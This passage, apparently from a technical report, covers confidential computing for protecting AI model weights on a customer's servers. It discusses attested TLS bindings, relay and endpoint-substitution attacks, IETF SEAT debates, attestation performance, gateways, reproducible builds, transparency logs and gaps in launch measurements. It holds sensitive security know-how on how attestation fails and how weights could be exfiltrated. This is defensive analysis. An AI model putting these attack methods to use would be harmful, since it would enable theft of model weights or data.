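| Fault | Entries | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Relay, or no link between the evidence and the TLS session | Cocos AI (3), Edgeless Systems (1), Privasys (5) | 7.4–7.8 |
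| Diversion | Privasys (1) | 7.4 |
| The machine can change after the check | Privasys (1) | 6.3 |
| Errors in the code that checks evidence | Cocos AI (2) | 9.1 |
| Substitution of software images | Edgeless Systems (1) | 9.0–10.0 |

The three Cocos AI entries in the top row describe the same flaw. The draft lists the company's advisory, the CVE and the corresponding entry in the European Union's database separately. The five Privasys entries describe one missing link in five pieces of software.

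The three highest scores don't measure how bad the relay problem is. One of the Cocos AI bugs made its verifier accept AMD evidence with missing or empty report data. A client with that bug would accept a report about any connection, however good the protocol's binding was, even after moving to post-handshake attestation. The other Cocos AI bug affected only the code that checks Intel TDX evidence, which also suggests an error in the program rather than in the protocol. The image-substitution flaw doesn't concern the TLS connection.

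The empty report data is probably the most useful warning in the list for the laboratory. An attacker can exploit the bug without a stolen key, and an ordinary test with a genuine server wouldn't reveal it, because such a server always fills in the field. The laboratory should test its verifier with reports whose report data is missing, empty, too short or copied from another connection, and check that it rejects them all.

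Sardar and colleagues also compare the score of 7.5 with the scores of known hardware attacks on TEEs, the highest of which is 5.9 in their list. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But their list has no score for WireTap or TEE.fail, two attacks that need physical access, because neither has a CVE. A laboratory whose weights are in the customer's building should worry about those attacks at least as much as about weaknesses in attested TLS.

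### Does the binding need a shared secret?

Sheffer and colleagues' early-attestation draft no longer uses the binder from the withdrawn TLS-a design. Its binder now combines a hash of the ClientHello and ServerHello with the server's public key. Sardar and colleagues argue that this still doesn't prevent relay attacks, because the binder contains no secret shared by the client and server. The binder alone therefore doesn't prove that the VM has the connection's keys. They cite the TLS+RA paper, whose design includes the shared secret in the report for this reason.

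Sheffer and colleagues answer that the binder has to be unique but doesn't have to be secret. Both sides contribute fresh values to the hello messages, so neither can make a new connection produce an old binder. An eavesdropper can copy the messages but can't complete the handshake, because he doesn't know the secrets behind the key shares. They conclude that their binder resists relays as well as an exporter value does.

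The list of seven bindings doesn't settle the dispute, because none of them includes the ServerHello, which contains the server's key share. If the binder includes that share, the customer can make the two binders match only by passing on the VM's own key share, and then he can't compute g^xy. A stolen TLS key doesn't change this, because it only signs the handshake. If he learned the secret behind the VM's key share, he could read the connection, but he could also compute g^xy, so adding g^xy to the report wouldn't stop him.

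Gu, Chen and colleagues' security proof for TLSLatch supports the same conclusion, since TLSLatch puts no shared secret in the report. But the proof assumes that the VM attests only key shares from its own TLS software.

A shared secret can guard against one kind of programming error that would break that assumption. Suppose a faulty program in the VM attests every handshake that passes through the machine, including some that end elsewhere. The program can compute a public binder for a connection it has only observed, but it can't compute one that includes the shared secret g^xy, because it doesn't know g^xy.

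Binding the report to the connection doesn't guard against a VM that will sign any value it receives. The customer's ordinary server is one end of the connection with the laboratory, so it has the connection's shared secret. Whichever binder the protocol used, the server could calculate the value that the laboratory expects and send it to the VM to sign.

The two sides also have different deployments in mind. Sheffer and colleagues allow the TLS software to run outside the TEE, and acknowledge that a compromised host could then try to get the TEE to sign a binder the host chose. They therefore require the TEE to check that the binder includes the public key that matches its private key. This stops the host from presenting a key of its own, but the host still has the traffic keys. Adding the shared secret wouldn't change that, because the host's TLS software also knows the secret.

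The early-attestation binder can't meet the goal for the application key, because the VM computes the binder before the handshake has produced that key. However, a customer who doesn't know g^xy can't derive the application key, so missing this goal doesn't obviously give him a way to read the weights.

If all the TLS software runs in the VM and the VM attests only its own connections, Sheffer and colleagues seem to have the better argument about relays. But they say their protocol still needs formal validation. Sardar and colleagues have submitted another formal analysis of intra-handshake designs for publication, and it could reveal a problem that this reasoning misses.

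### Keys that nobody can copy

Another way to stop the relay is to make sure nobody can steal the VM's TLS key. The nonce and public key together would then be enough, as the "rejected" entry in the table shows.

Sheffer and colleagues require the software to generate this key inside the TEE and never let it leave. They warn that a client can't detect a key that came from outside without additional safeguards. The hash of a public key is the same wherever the private key is kept. The platform might attest that it created the key and won't export it. Otherwise the client has to rely on the measured software, for instance by reading its source code and confirming that the code matches the measurement.

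A separate security chip can hold a key and sign with it without revealing it. The system that Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet modelled uses one for the server's long-term key. This protects the key from a bug like Heartbleed, since the key isn't in the VM's memory. It helps less against the customer, who owns the chip. He doesn't need to copy the key if the chip will sign a handshake for his ordinary server. The chip must therefore accept requests only from the approved VM, and the laboratory needs evidence that it does.

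Standards for this are at an early stage. In March 2026, IETF participants discussed a first draft on binding keys to attested machines in the thread *New Version Notification for draft-reddy-rats-key-binding-00.txt*. One participant replied that solving relay attacks was very important.

### Endpoint substitution

Gu, Chen and colleagues approached the problem from the attacker's side. They define an endpoint-substitution relay as any attack in which the client accepts the wrong endpoint, the attacker reads what the client sends, and the real service still does the work so that nothing looks wrong. They then ask what an attacker needs in order to succeed, and describe two sufficient combinations:

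```
service credential + accepted TEE
service credential + ordinary machine + receiving secret
```

The service credential is whatever the client uses to identify the server, typically the private key for its certificate. The receiving secret lets a machine read data that the client sends in reliance on a particular report. In the combination that includes an accepted TEE, the attacker must also be able to extract the client's data from that TEE.

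The customer already has the service credential, because he owns the server's name. The attack then depends on whether he can get either the receiving secret or an accepted TEE that leaks. That question is useful for comparing designs, including two that don't rely on the ordinary TLS key. HTTPA encrypts data to a key generated in the TEE. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, encrypts each request to the key of an attested server.

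| Design | Receiving secret | Does the service credential include it? | How long the binding lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with an ordinary certificate authority | The server's TLS private key | Yes | As long as the key is in use |
| HTTPA | The key that decrypts the client's secret | No | Until the operator renews it |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The server's key for decrypting requests | No | Until Apple renews it |
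| TLS+RA and TLSLatch | The secret behind the server's key share | No | One connection |

With RA-TLS and an ordinary certificate, one theft gives the attacker both the service credential and the receiving secret. Gu, Chen and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep the two separate, so that a stolen certificate key isn't enough. They also recommend limiting how long a receiving secret stays valid, though not necessarily to a single connection.

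The comparison doesn't include the early-attestation binder, but the same reasoning would group it with TLS+RA, as long as the TLS software runs in the VM. This is because the attacker has to learn the secret behind a key share, which the certificate's private key doesn't reveal.

The combination with an accepted TEE is harder to prevent, because binding doesn't help when the accepted machine leaks. A customer who has broken one chip could truthfully present it as the endpoint, with a valid certificate and a correctly bound report. Gu, Chen and colleagues note that a service can require its own authorisation for each machine as well as the chip maker's signature. They don't claim that their two combinations cover every way of stealing a client's data.

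### Where the SEAT group stands

The SEAT group is supposed to produce one standard for attested TLS. Its IETF charter lets the protocol use TLS extensions and exporters, but not add or change TLS messages or alter how TLS derives its keys. It also calls for formal analysis alongside the specification work.

These limits have shaped the dispute over shared secrets. In January 2026, Eric Rescorla, the editor of the TLS 1.3 specification, objected to an early version of Sheffer and colleagues' draft in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter* (Rescorla, 2026). He took no position on the draft's security, but said that it "plainly violates" the charter by adding a message and extending the key derivation. Sheffer and colleagues then moved the evidence into an extension and separated the binder from TLS's own keys. Their critics think a secure intra-handshake design needs the kind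 of deep changes that the charter rules out. If the critics are right, the group would have to choose post-handshake attestation or ask for a new charter.

The group hasn't ruled out attestation during the handshake. According to Sardar (2026), the IETF area director who oversees the group told it to explore that option exhaustively. In July, Ritz and colleagues presented a common architecture that includes attestation both during and after the handshake. In their diagrams, an intra-handshake binding copies a hash of the hello messages, a post-handshake binding copies an exporter secret, and neither changes how TLS derives its keys. They offered the architecture as input to the group's work and did not choose between the two.

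Four of the five people who wrote the early-attestation draft also worked on the main post-handshake draft, which uses exported authenticators. So the two sides disagree about whether intra-handshake attestation is secure and useful enough to standardise as well, not about whether post-handshake attestation works.

*Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) collects opinions from members of the group. Sardar is the first author of the post-handshake draft, and the document argues for that approach, but it also quotes some objections.

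- Ayoub Benaissa said his team built a working post-handshake protocol in a matter of weeks, because it needed no changes to the TLS library. An intra-handshake protocol would have to wait for the major libraries to add it.
- Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, whose product attests during the handshake, found that TLS error messages contain too little information to explain why a check failed.
- Michael Richardson, discussing a related protocol, argued that machines need repeated checks anyway. Code that runs only when a machine first joins would keep its bugs, because it runs only once.
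- Yaroslav Rosomakho, one of the group's chairs but speaking for himself, warned that a delay just after a connection opens can disrupt streaming more than a delay during the handshake. He suggested a separate layer that holds back application data until attestation succeeds.

The group has been slow to reach a decision. In November 2025, it was asked to adopt the exported-authenticator draft. Only 10 of the 27 people who answered a poll had read the draft, according to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT*, and one of the chairs pointed out that the group hadn't yet agreed on its use cases. By September 2026, according to its document list, the group had adopted a use-case document but neither protocol.

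Without waiting for the group to decide, the laboratory can check an exporter value after the handshake and withhold its key until the check has passed. Sheffer and colleagues accept an exporter value as an equally valid way to identify a connection, and their critics prefer it.

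## What does attested TLS cost, and what happens at gateways?

Checking an exporter value after the handshake adds a hardware signature and at least one extra exchange of messages to each connection. The laboratory will hardly notice this overhead because it makes only one connection, to send one key. A service that answers chat requests may open hundreds of connections a second, and at that rate the overhead can rule out some designs.

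### Where the time goes

On a fast network, producing the attestation report is usually the slowest step. Weinhold and colleagues timed TLS+RA with the client and server on the same machine to exclude network delay. An AMD SEV-SNP machine rented from Amazon (a c6a.large) took 6 ms to produce a report. A separate security chip, an Infineon TPM attached to a Raspberry Pi 4, took 210 ms.

Checking the report can take about 0.5 ms, according to the figure for an Intel TDX quote in *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* by Flashbots, which builds systems for ordering transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. That figure assumes the verifier already has the chip maker's certificates and version data. Otherwise, the verifier has to fetch them over the network, sometimes from several places. The client of one Alibaba Cloud product gets the expected software values from a public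 log and the hardware values from Intel and other services before it connects.

If a remote service appraises the evidence, the client also has to wait for that service, and can't connect while it is down. In the passport arrangement, this wait happens before the client connects.

Extra round trips add more delay as the distance grows. TLS+RA adds none, because the report travels inside the handshake. When Weinhold and colleagues simulated a network delay of 80 ms each way, roughly the delay between two continents, AMD attestation lengthened the handshake by only 5%. They also tried attesting after the handshake, as HTTPA does, which doubles the number of round trips. Connection setup then took more than twice as long as with plain TLS when the delay was 10 ms or more each way. The laboratory's exporter check needs one request and one reply, which together take 160 ms between continents.

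### TLSLatch compared with plain TLS

Gu, Chen and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a Hygon confidential VM with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. Clients on a local network opened a new connection for every request. A 1 KB request took 6.09 ms from Linux, 13.04 ms from Windows and 10.53 ms from macOS, 2.89 to 5.84 ms longer than with plain TLS. In a separate Linux test, with 1 KB sent in each direction, plain TLS took 2.19 ms and TLSLatch 6.10 ms.

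A very short request on a fast network can take nearly three times as long as with plain TLS. But the added time stayed at about 4 ms when the researchers raised the round-trip time to 100 ms, and few users would notice that on such a slow connection. The delay also matters little for large transfers, because TLSLatch stops handling the traffic once the check has passed. Sending 64 MB took 4.6% longer than plain TLS on Linux, 1.7% on Windows and 0.4% on macOS.

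The savings that Gu, Chen and colleagues put in their abstract are larger, but they compare TLSLatch with other attested channels:

- For 1 KB requests, TLSLatch took 56.9–65.5% less time than TNG, an open-source gateway, in the mode that puts the application's TLS connection inside a second, attested tunnel.
- For 64 MB requests, it took 43.8–82.4% less time than Confidential MaaS, Alibaba Cloud's service for running AI models on encrypted requests.

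TLSLatch's strongest rival depends on the size of the request. At 1 KB, Confidential MaaS was faster than TLSLatch because its client and server reused a key they had already agreed on. The timing excluded the 5.78 to 10.86 ms they took to agree on it. TLS+RA, tested only on Linux, finished a 1 KB request in 6.10 ms, practically the same as TLSLatch. Gu, Chen and colleagues adapted the rival systems to Hygon's hardware themselves, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

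### Why reports form a queue

A delay of a few milliseconds per connection is harmless if the hardware can sign many attestation reports at once, but it often signs them one at a time.

When Gu, Chen and colleagues sent 64 requests at once, TLSLatch completed 271 a second, TLS+RA 291, and plain TLS about 3,075. A Hygon attestation report takes 3.369 ms to generate, so a machine that generates one at a time can produce at most 297 a second. That limit explains nearly all of the difference between plain TLS and the other two.

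Flashbots found a much lower limit for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. A quote took about 39 ms, and two requested together took almost exactly twice as long. All the confidential VMs on a physical machine share one quoting enclave, so a VM may also have to wait for quotes requested by the others.

| Hardware | Measured by | Time per report | Most reports per second, made one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
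| Hygon CSV | Gu, Chen and colleagues | 3.4 ms | 297 |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Amazon | Weinhold and colleagues | 6 ms | 167 |
| Intel TDX on Google Cloud | Flashbots | 39 ms | 26 |
| Infineon TPM with a Raspberry Pi 4 | Weinhold and colleagues | 210 ms | 5 |

Connections start to wait well before they reach this limit, because they don't arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and each report takes a fixed time s, queueing theory gives the average wait before the hardware starts on a report:

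```
u            = connections per second × s
average wait = s × u / (2 × (1 − u))
```

Here u is the share of the time that the hardware is busy. With s rounded to 40 ms, the waits are as follows.

| New connections per second | Hardware busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 13 ms |
| 20 | 80% | 80 ms |
| 24 | 96% | 480 ms |
| 30 | All the time | Grows without limit |

A provider can limit attestations to a lower rate than the chip does. Gonzalez and Kolga (2025) report in *Don't Trust, Verify* that Google Cloud's attestation service allows each project five attestations a second by default.

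### Using one report for many connections

One remedy is to use each report for several connections. TLSLatch's batch mode checks connections in groups after they open. With a check every five seconds, one report covered between 11 and 18 connections on average, and the server reached 94.1% of the speed of plain TLS. The client learned the result 4.4 to 4.7 seconds after the oldest connection in the group opened.

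Flashbots changed its protocol instead. *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* explains that Flashbots began with certificate binding, as in RA-TLS, then moved to exporter values to get fresh reports and use ordinary certificates. Flashbots later returned to certificate binding for three reasons.

- Speed. Flashbots was building a marketplace that had to send large amounts of transaction data to several confidential VMs as fast as possible. That meant opening many connections at once, and they all waited for quotes.
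- Load balancing. A load balancer spreads connections over several servers, and the client can't choose which one it gets. A client that had already checked one server might reach another next time and have to start again.
- Starting up. If the private key for an ordinary certificate must never leave the VM, the VM needs a new certificate every time it starts. A problem at the certificate authority, or its limit on how many certificates it will issue, could then stop the whole network just when Flashbots was restarting every machine to install an urgent fix.

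In the new design, the client opens one TLS connection inside another. The outer connection uses an ordinary certificate from a certificate authority, and its private key may be kept outside the TEE. The inner connection works like RA-TLS, where the VM's own certificate contains the report. The VM can renew this certificate as often as Flashbots likes, and clients don't need to recheck a certificate they have already checked.

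The second handshake added about 0.35 ms to a 0.6 ms handshake. Throughput fell by 15% for a 512 kB transfer, mostly because of the second handshake. Encrypting everything twice added 0.6 nanoseconds per byte, or 6%.

This design brings back the weaknesses of RA-TLS. Without a nonce, the client can't tell how old the report is. A short validity period for the certificate helps, but Flashbots admits that it doesn't solve the problem and has asked for suggestions. The certificate's dates come from the VM's clock, which the host may be able to influence. A stolen inner private key also makes a relay attack possible.

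The outer certificate doesn't make up for this, since it shows only that the domain's owner endorses the server. Flashbots can accept that where it owns the domain, but in the laboratory's case the customer owns the domain.

Gonzalez and Kolga describe a compromise in Oak Session, a Google library. The TEE generates a signing key and obtains an attestation token containing the key's hash. For each new connection, the TEE signs a value derived from that connection's handshake, and the client checks the signature and the token. Every connection gets its own binding, but the slow attestation happens only when the token needs renewing. The signature proves that the other end has the key now, but the measurements in the token may be some minutes old, and a stolen signing key would still defeat the scheme.

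A server can also leave the choice to the client. Flashbots' earlier post suggests filling the 64 bytes of report data with two 32-byte values, the hash of the certificate's public key and an exporter value. A client can check both, but many HTTPS libraries can't compute exporter values, so clients that rely on them check only the public key.

### When TLS ends at a gateway

Large services usually put a gateway or load balancer in front of their servers. The client's TLS connection often ends at this gateway, which reads the request to decide where to send it and opens a second connection to the chosen server. Whoever operates such a gateway can read everything that passes through it.

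An exporter check rejects such a gateway just as it rejects a relay attack. This is correct, because the client's data would be readable outside the TEE.

The operator can instead configure the gateway to pass the encrypted traffic through unopened, so that TLS ends in the TEE. TLSLatch works with gateways configured this way. But the gateway can no longer route requests by their content, and every server needs a private key for the service's certificate. Gonzalez and Kolga point out that sharing such keys among many servers gives attackers more places to steal them from.

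The gateway can also run in its own TEE, as Phala's does on an Intel TDX machine. The gateway can read the traffic, but the operator can't read the gateway's memory. The client then has to trust the gateway's code as well as the application's.

Most of the confidential AI services described here leave the gateway unchanged and add a second layer of encryption. Cohere uses Oblivious HTTP, a standard for encrypting individual web requests to a known public key.

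1. The confidential VM generates a key pair and puts the public key in its attestation evidence. The private key never leaves the TEE.
2. A proxy program on the user's side fetches the public key and the evidence, and checks them.
3. The proxy encrypts each request to that key and sends the result through the load balancer.
4. The load balancer forwards the request without being able to decrypt it.
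5. The VM decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer, which the proxy decrypts.

It no longer matters where the outer TLS connection ends, because it carries only data that is already encrypted. The gateway can still see when a user sends a request and roughly how long the request is.

The proxy checks the evidence when it fetches the key, and can then send many requests. On AMD machines, every fetch needs a new report because the proxy sends its own nonce, but on Intel machines one token can serve many users. Cohere also rotates the keys, which limits how many recorded requests a thief could decrypt with a stolen key.

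Alibaba Cloud's Confidential MaaS has the same structure, according to Gu, Chen and colleagues. The client makes an ordinary HTTPS connection to the gateway, and inside it sends data encrypted for the machine that runs the model. Attestation covers that machine's public key, which the two sides use to set up the keys for their messages. The inner layer takes a lot of processor time for big requests, because the client has to encrypt all the data again and convert it to text. For a 64 MB request from Linux, the protection software used 365 ms on the client, compared with a little over 1 ms for TLSLatch. A typical chat message is a few kilobytes, so this would rarely matter.

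A company can also add the inner layer without changing its application. Alibaba Cloud's *Securely Deploy vLLM Inference Services in ACK Heterogeneous Confidential Computing Clusters* describes a setup in which one TNG program on the user's machine encrypts requests and another, beside the model in the TEE, decrypts them. The load balancer between the two handles only encrypted data. Each time the service starts, a verifier checks the CPU and the GPU and releases the key to the model. It does not repeat this check for each request.

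### One key and many chat requests

The laboratory's transfer follows the same pattern. Suppose the encrypted weights take up 500 GB and the link to the customer carries 10 gigabits a second, so copying them takes 400 seconds. Suppose also that the laboratory saves no time on the check, spending 1 second fetching new certificates and revocation lists, 2 seconds waiting for a remote service to appraise the GPU, 0.16 seconds on an extra round trip and 0.04 seconds on the CPU's report. The check then takes 3.2 seconds, or 0.8% of the copying time, and the laboratory repeats it only when the server restarts.

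Sending only the key through the attested channel also saves time. At Flashbots' figure of 0.6 nanoseconds per byte, a second layer of encryption would add 300 seconds of processing for the whole model but only about 19 nanoseconds for the key.

The key needn't pass through the customer's gateway. NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* describes a deployment in which users' requests come in through the site's existing gateway, while the confidential machine connects out to fetch the key. An exporter value works whichever side opens the connection. But some companies also decrypt outgoing traffic to inspect it, which would make the laboratory's check fail. The customer would then have to exempt this connection, or the laboratory could encrypt the key with a public key from the attestation report.

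Suppose the model is running and 200 chat requests arrive each second, each on a new connection. A user normally sees the first words after 0.3 seconds. Repeating the laboratory's whole check for each connection would raise that to 3.5 seconds, even without a queue. But each report takes 40 ms, so the server can make only 25 a second, and the queue grows by 175 requests every second. After a minute, 10,500 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait seven minutes. Eight physical machines could make 200 reports a second, with no spare capacity.

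If the server instead renews its attested key every five minutes, 60,000 requests can share one report, provided all users accept the same token. If each user's software requires its own nonce, the number of reports grows with the number of users. With 6,000 users each fetching the key every five minutes, the server has to make 20 reports a second, which keeps the hardware busy 80% of the time. A service of that size would need more machines, less frequent checks, or a shared token.

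## What does a matching measurement say about what the code will do?

The verifier compares the same measurement with the same reference value whether a server produces a report for every connection or one every five minutes. If they match, the laboratory knows which software the customer's server loaded. The match doesn't show that this software keeps the weights in memory, leaves them out of its logs, has no remote login and sends nothing to an outside address. Somebody has to establish that by examining the code before the laboratory approves its hash.

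Code can match its expected measurement and still leak secrets. One component of Contrast, the Edgeless Systems product, wrote secret keys to a log by default. The keys protected encrypted storage, and anyone with permission to read the log could read them, according to GitHub's *Workload secrets leak to logs on INFO level (v1.12.1)* (2025). A verifier would have found nothing wrong, because the hardware had loaded exactly the release that Edgeless Systems published.

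NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that the company's confidential computing design doesn't protect against an application that logs its users' data or against a malicious program supplied by the model's owner.

### From source code to report

Five steps connect a property of the code to an attestation report.

1. An auditor reads the source code and confirms that it has the property.
2. A build system turns the source into a virtual machine image.
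3. The publisher releases the image and its hash.
4. The verifier computes the measurement that this image should produce at launch, and stores it as a reference value.
5. The hardware measures what the host loads, and the verifier compares the result with the reference value.

A match confirms only that the server loaded the expected build. The auditor may have missed a bug, or an attacker on the build server may have added code that isn't in the source.

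Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a model owner must be able to confirm which software is running and also audit the path of the weights through it. For models whose theft would be especially dangerous, they cite a RAND report that calls for the code in the TEE to be specified in advance, audited and signed.

In the laboratory's case, the auditor would start where the program decrypts the weights and follow them from there. Some leaks are easy to overlook. If the inference program crashes, the operating system may save a copy of the program's memory to disk, and if memory runs short, it may move parts of that memory to a swap file. Either would put decrypted weights on a disk that the customer owns. The auditor should also look for functions that save the model to a file, and for any way to load extra code while the program is running.

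### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. A compiler may insert the current time, a packaging tool may store files in whatever order the disk returns them, and the build may download the newest version of a library. Any one of these differences completely changes the hash, so an outsider can't tell a harmless difference from a back door by comparing hashes.

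A publisher can make a build reproducible as follows.

1. It names an exact version of the source and lists the hash of every library and tool that the build needs.
2. It removes the variation, for instance by setting all timestamps to one fixed date and sorting the files.
3. It builds the image and publishes the hash.
4. Other people build the image on their own machines and compare hashes.
5. They compute the expected launch measurement from the image and compare it with the publisher's reference value.

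If someone has tampered with the publisher's build server, the hashes in step 4 will differ. But if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, it can put the same back door into every copy, and all the hashes will match. The hashes can also match when the source itself is unsafe.

The laboratory can have two separate teams build the image and compare hashes, without publishing anything, so that one employee with access to a build server can't secretly add code that copies the weights.

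The laboratory can't rebuild some parts of the image from source, such as the closed-source parts of NVIDIA's CUDA software. It can record their hashes, which ensures that every server gets the same files, but it has to trust NVIDIA or examine the machine code to judge what those files do.

### Transparency logs and Private Cloud Compute

A transparency log is a public list that lets a publisher add entries but not change or remove them without detection. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the log Apple uses for its service of the same name, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop.

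1. Apple builds a new release and adds the measurements of all its code to the log.
2. Apple publishes the software image within 90 days of the log entry, or once the relevant update is available, if that comes sooner.
3. A server in Apple's data centre starts the release and produces an attestation.
4. The user's device checks that the measurements match a release in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it.
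5. Researchers download the image, compare it with the logged measurements and look for code that breaks Apple's promises.

Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a hash tree. We can illustrate this with the toy hash from earlier, the remainder after division by 97. Suppose a log has four entries with the hashes 11, 22, 33 and 44. Joining the first two gives 1122, whose hash is 55, and joining the other two gives 3344, whose hash is 46. Joining 55 and 46 gives 5546, whose hash, 17, is the root of the tree. The log's operator signs the root.

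To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the numbers 44 and 55. The device joins 33 and 44 to get 46, joins 55 and 46 to get 17, and compares the result with the signed root. Such a proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. If the operator later changed the third entry to 34, the root would become 20, and anyone who had kept the old root could prove that the log had changed.

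A dishonest operator could still show one log to a chosen victim and another to everyone else. People can catch this only by comparing the log roots they have received. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers verify the log's consistency and run, modify and debug a release on a Mac.

Researchers are meant to confirm that Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, that only logs and metrics Apple defined in advance can leave a server, and that a server can't load additional code while it is running. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that gives full control of what code runs.

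A transparency log makes a bad release easier to discover but doesn't prevent one. A device can accept a new release as soon as it is in the log, which may be up to 90 days before outsiders can inspect it. That may be good enough for a chat user, since Apple would be leaving public evidence of its own misconduct. It would be a poor basis for releasing the laboratory's key, because finding the flaw three months later wouldn't recover stolen weights.

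Apple both runs the servers and vouches for their hardware, as Amazon does with Nitro Enclaves, but outside checks reduce this problem somewhat. An independent observer monitors Apple's inspection of new servers. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) includes a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's controls over the provisioning system for the year to April 2026.

### When the source is closed

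Apple publishes the source of some components, including the code that creates and checks attestations and the filter for outgoing logs. Outside researchers can't rebuild a whole release from these parts, but they can examine its machine code, which is slower than reading source and makes it easier to miss things. A matching measurement then confirms that the servers run the same file they examined.

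The laboratory's customer is in a similar position. It will give confidential records to an inference program that the laboratory wrote, and the laboratory may not want to show anyone the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a data owner who can't verify the program and follow the data through it has to trust the model owner.

NVIDIA says the parties usually agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, rather than giving each other unrestricted access to their source code. For heavily regulated data, they may add a source code review, an outside audit or evidence of a reproducible build.

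The customer owns the network, which gives him one protection that doesn't depend on reading code. He can block every outgoing connection except the one that fetches the key, and limit how much data that connection carries. A dishonest program could then hide a few records in the key request but couldn't send out the whole archive.

### What the measurement leaves out

Even a perfect audit covers only the code the auditor saw. A confidential VM also takes in files, settings and devices from the host, and the launch measurement often omits them. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package* summarises several flaws in Contrast that come from such inputs.

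- Hardware tables. When a VM starts, the host passes it tables that describe its devices. The tables can contain small programs, which the Linux kernel runs. In an attack called BadAML, the host puts a malicious program there and gains control of code running inside the VM.
- Containers. A container is a package with an application and the libraries it needs, and operators often start containers after the VM has launched. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two groups of containers on the same machine have the same attestation in its system, even if they run different programs.
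- Environment variables and arguments. These settings can change a log level or a network address without changing the program. Release notes from Confidential Containers, an open-source project, warned that an early version didn't measure environment variables.
- Disks. The host can prepare a disk that appears encrypted but isn't. GitLab's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* (2025) describes one that accepts any passphrase and stores everything unencrypted. The VM would then write its secrets where the host could read them.
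- Secrets supplied at startup. Contrast has a coordinator, a program that checks the other machines and derives their secrets. When it restarted, it didn't verify the secret seed that it received. An attacker could therefore run a genuine coordinator with a seed of his own choice, from which he could compute the same secrets.

The measurement was correct in all these cases. The laboratory's software has to check or ignore every input the host can supply, and the auditor needs a list of those inputs.

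### Verified file systems

A disk is too large to hash each time a VM starts, so Linux can check it piece by piece with a feature called dm-verity. The laboratory divides the root file system, which contains the operating system and the inference program, into 4 kB blocks. It builds a hash tree over them and puts the root of the tree in the kernel's command line. If the launch measurement covers the command line, it indirectly covers every block on the disk.

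When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes the block and checks the hashes on the path up to the root. With the four hashes from the log example, altering the third block from 33 to 34 changes the root from 17 to 20, so the kernel returns an error instead of the altered data. In practice, one 4 kB block holds 128 SHA-256 hashes, so a 100 GB disk needs four levels of hash blocks.

This works only for a disk that never changes. The program must write temporary files somewhere else, such as in the VM's encrypted memory or on a disk that the VM encrypts with a new random key each time it starts.

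### Container policies

If the server runs containers, the approved software in the VM can decide which containers may start. The laboratory writes a policy that lists the permitted images, commands, environment variables and disks. The host passes the policy to the VM and puts the policy's hash in a field of the attestation report, such as HOST_DATA on AMD's chips. The software in the VM checks the policy against that hash and rejects any request the policy doesn't allow. The laboratory must check both the launch measurement, which shows that this software is running, and the hash, which shows which policy it received.

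The policy should identify each image by its hash, because someone can move a label such as "inference:latest" to another image. GitLab's *containerd* (2026) describes a flaw in a widely used program for running containers. An attacker who was allowed to start containers on a machine could attach any label to a malicious image, and other users of that label would then unknowingly run that image.

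An image's hash doesn't always determine how the image will be interpreted either. *gh0stEdit* (2025) explains that an image consists of layers, which several images can share, and that a description called a manifest lists them. An older advisory on GitHub describes how a malicious image could be interpreted in two ways with the same hash. The server that delivered it could choose the interpretation by changing a header outside the hashed data.

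The code that enforces the policy or unpacks the image can also have bugs. In April 2026, GitLab's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* reported that Contrast's policies didn't properly check requests to copy files, so a malicious host could overwrite files anywhere in the VM's root file system and take over the VM. NVD's *CVE-2026-47699 Detail* describes a bug in the unpacking code of Confidential Containers that let a crafted layer create a link outside its own directory.

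In August 2026, Edgeless Systems published an advisory about a more direct failure in Contrast, undetected image substitution. The flaw is among the highest-scoring entries in the count by Sardar and colleagues. With such a flaw, the laboratory can check every field of the report and still send the key to a program it never approved. A stricter comparison of hashes doesn't help, because the values in the report already match. The laboratory has to install a corrected version and withdraw the reference values for the affected versions.

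Confidential AI describes a design that releases the key only to a container with the right image and arguments. A container with the same image but different arguments gets the encrypted weights but no key.

### After the launch

An attacker can also take over the approved program while it is running. Suppose the inference server has a bug in the code that reads requests, and an attacker sends a request that makes the server copy part of its memory into the answer. The attacker gets pieces of the weights, but the launch measurement doesn't change, because it describes what the host loaded at launch.

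Runtime measurement records some later events. Linux can hash each program file before running it and extend a register with the hash, either in Intel's runtime registers or in a virtual TPM. If the attacker downloads a copying tool and runs it, the register changes, and he can't change it back. An attack that works entirely within the inference server's memory doesn't change the register, because no new file runs. If the attacker takes over the kernel, he can stop it from recording anything more.

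Repeated attestation makes these records useful. Every few minutes, the laboratory sends a new nonce and checks the resulting report, which would reveal an unapproved program file or older firmware. These checks can't detect everything that changes after a report is made. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that let a malicious host switch on debugging after attestation and forge the reports.

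Even a reliable check may come too late to stop a theft. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the laboratory's 500 GB of weights between two checks ten minutes apart. Limiting the server's outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second, which is plenty for text answers to a modest number of users, would make the same transfer take almost six days. The approved software in the VM has to enforce the limit, because the customer controls the network outside. A thief who had taken over the kernel could therefore bypass the limit, but one who had taken over only the inference program could not.

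### Software updates and rollback

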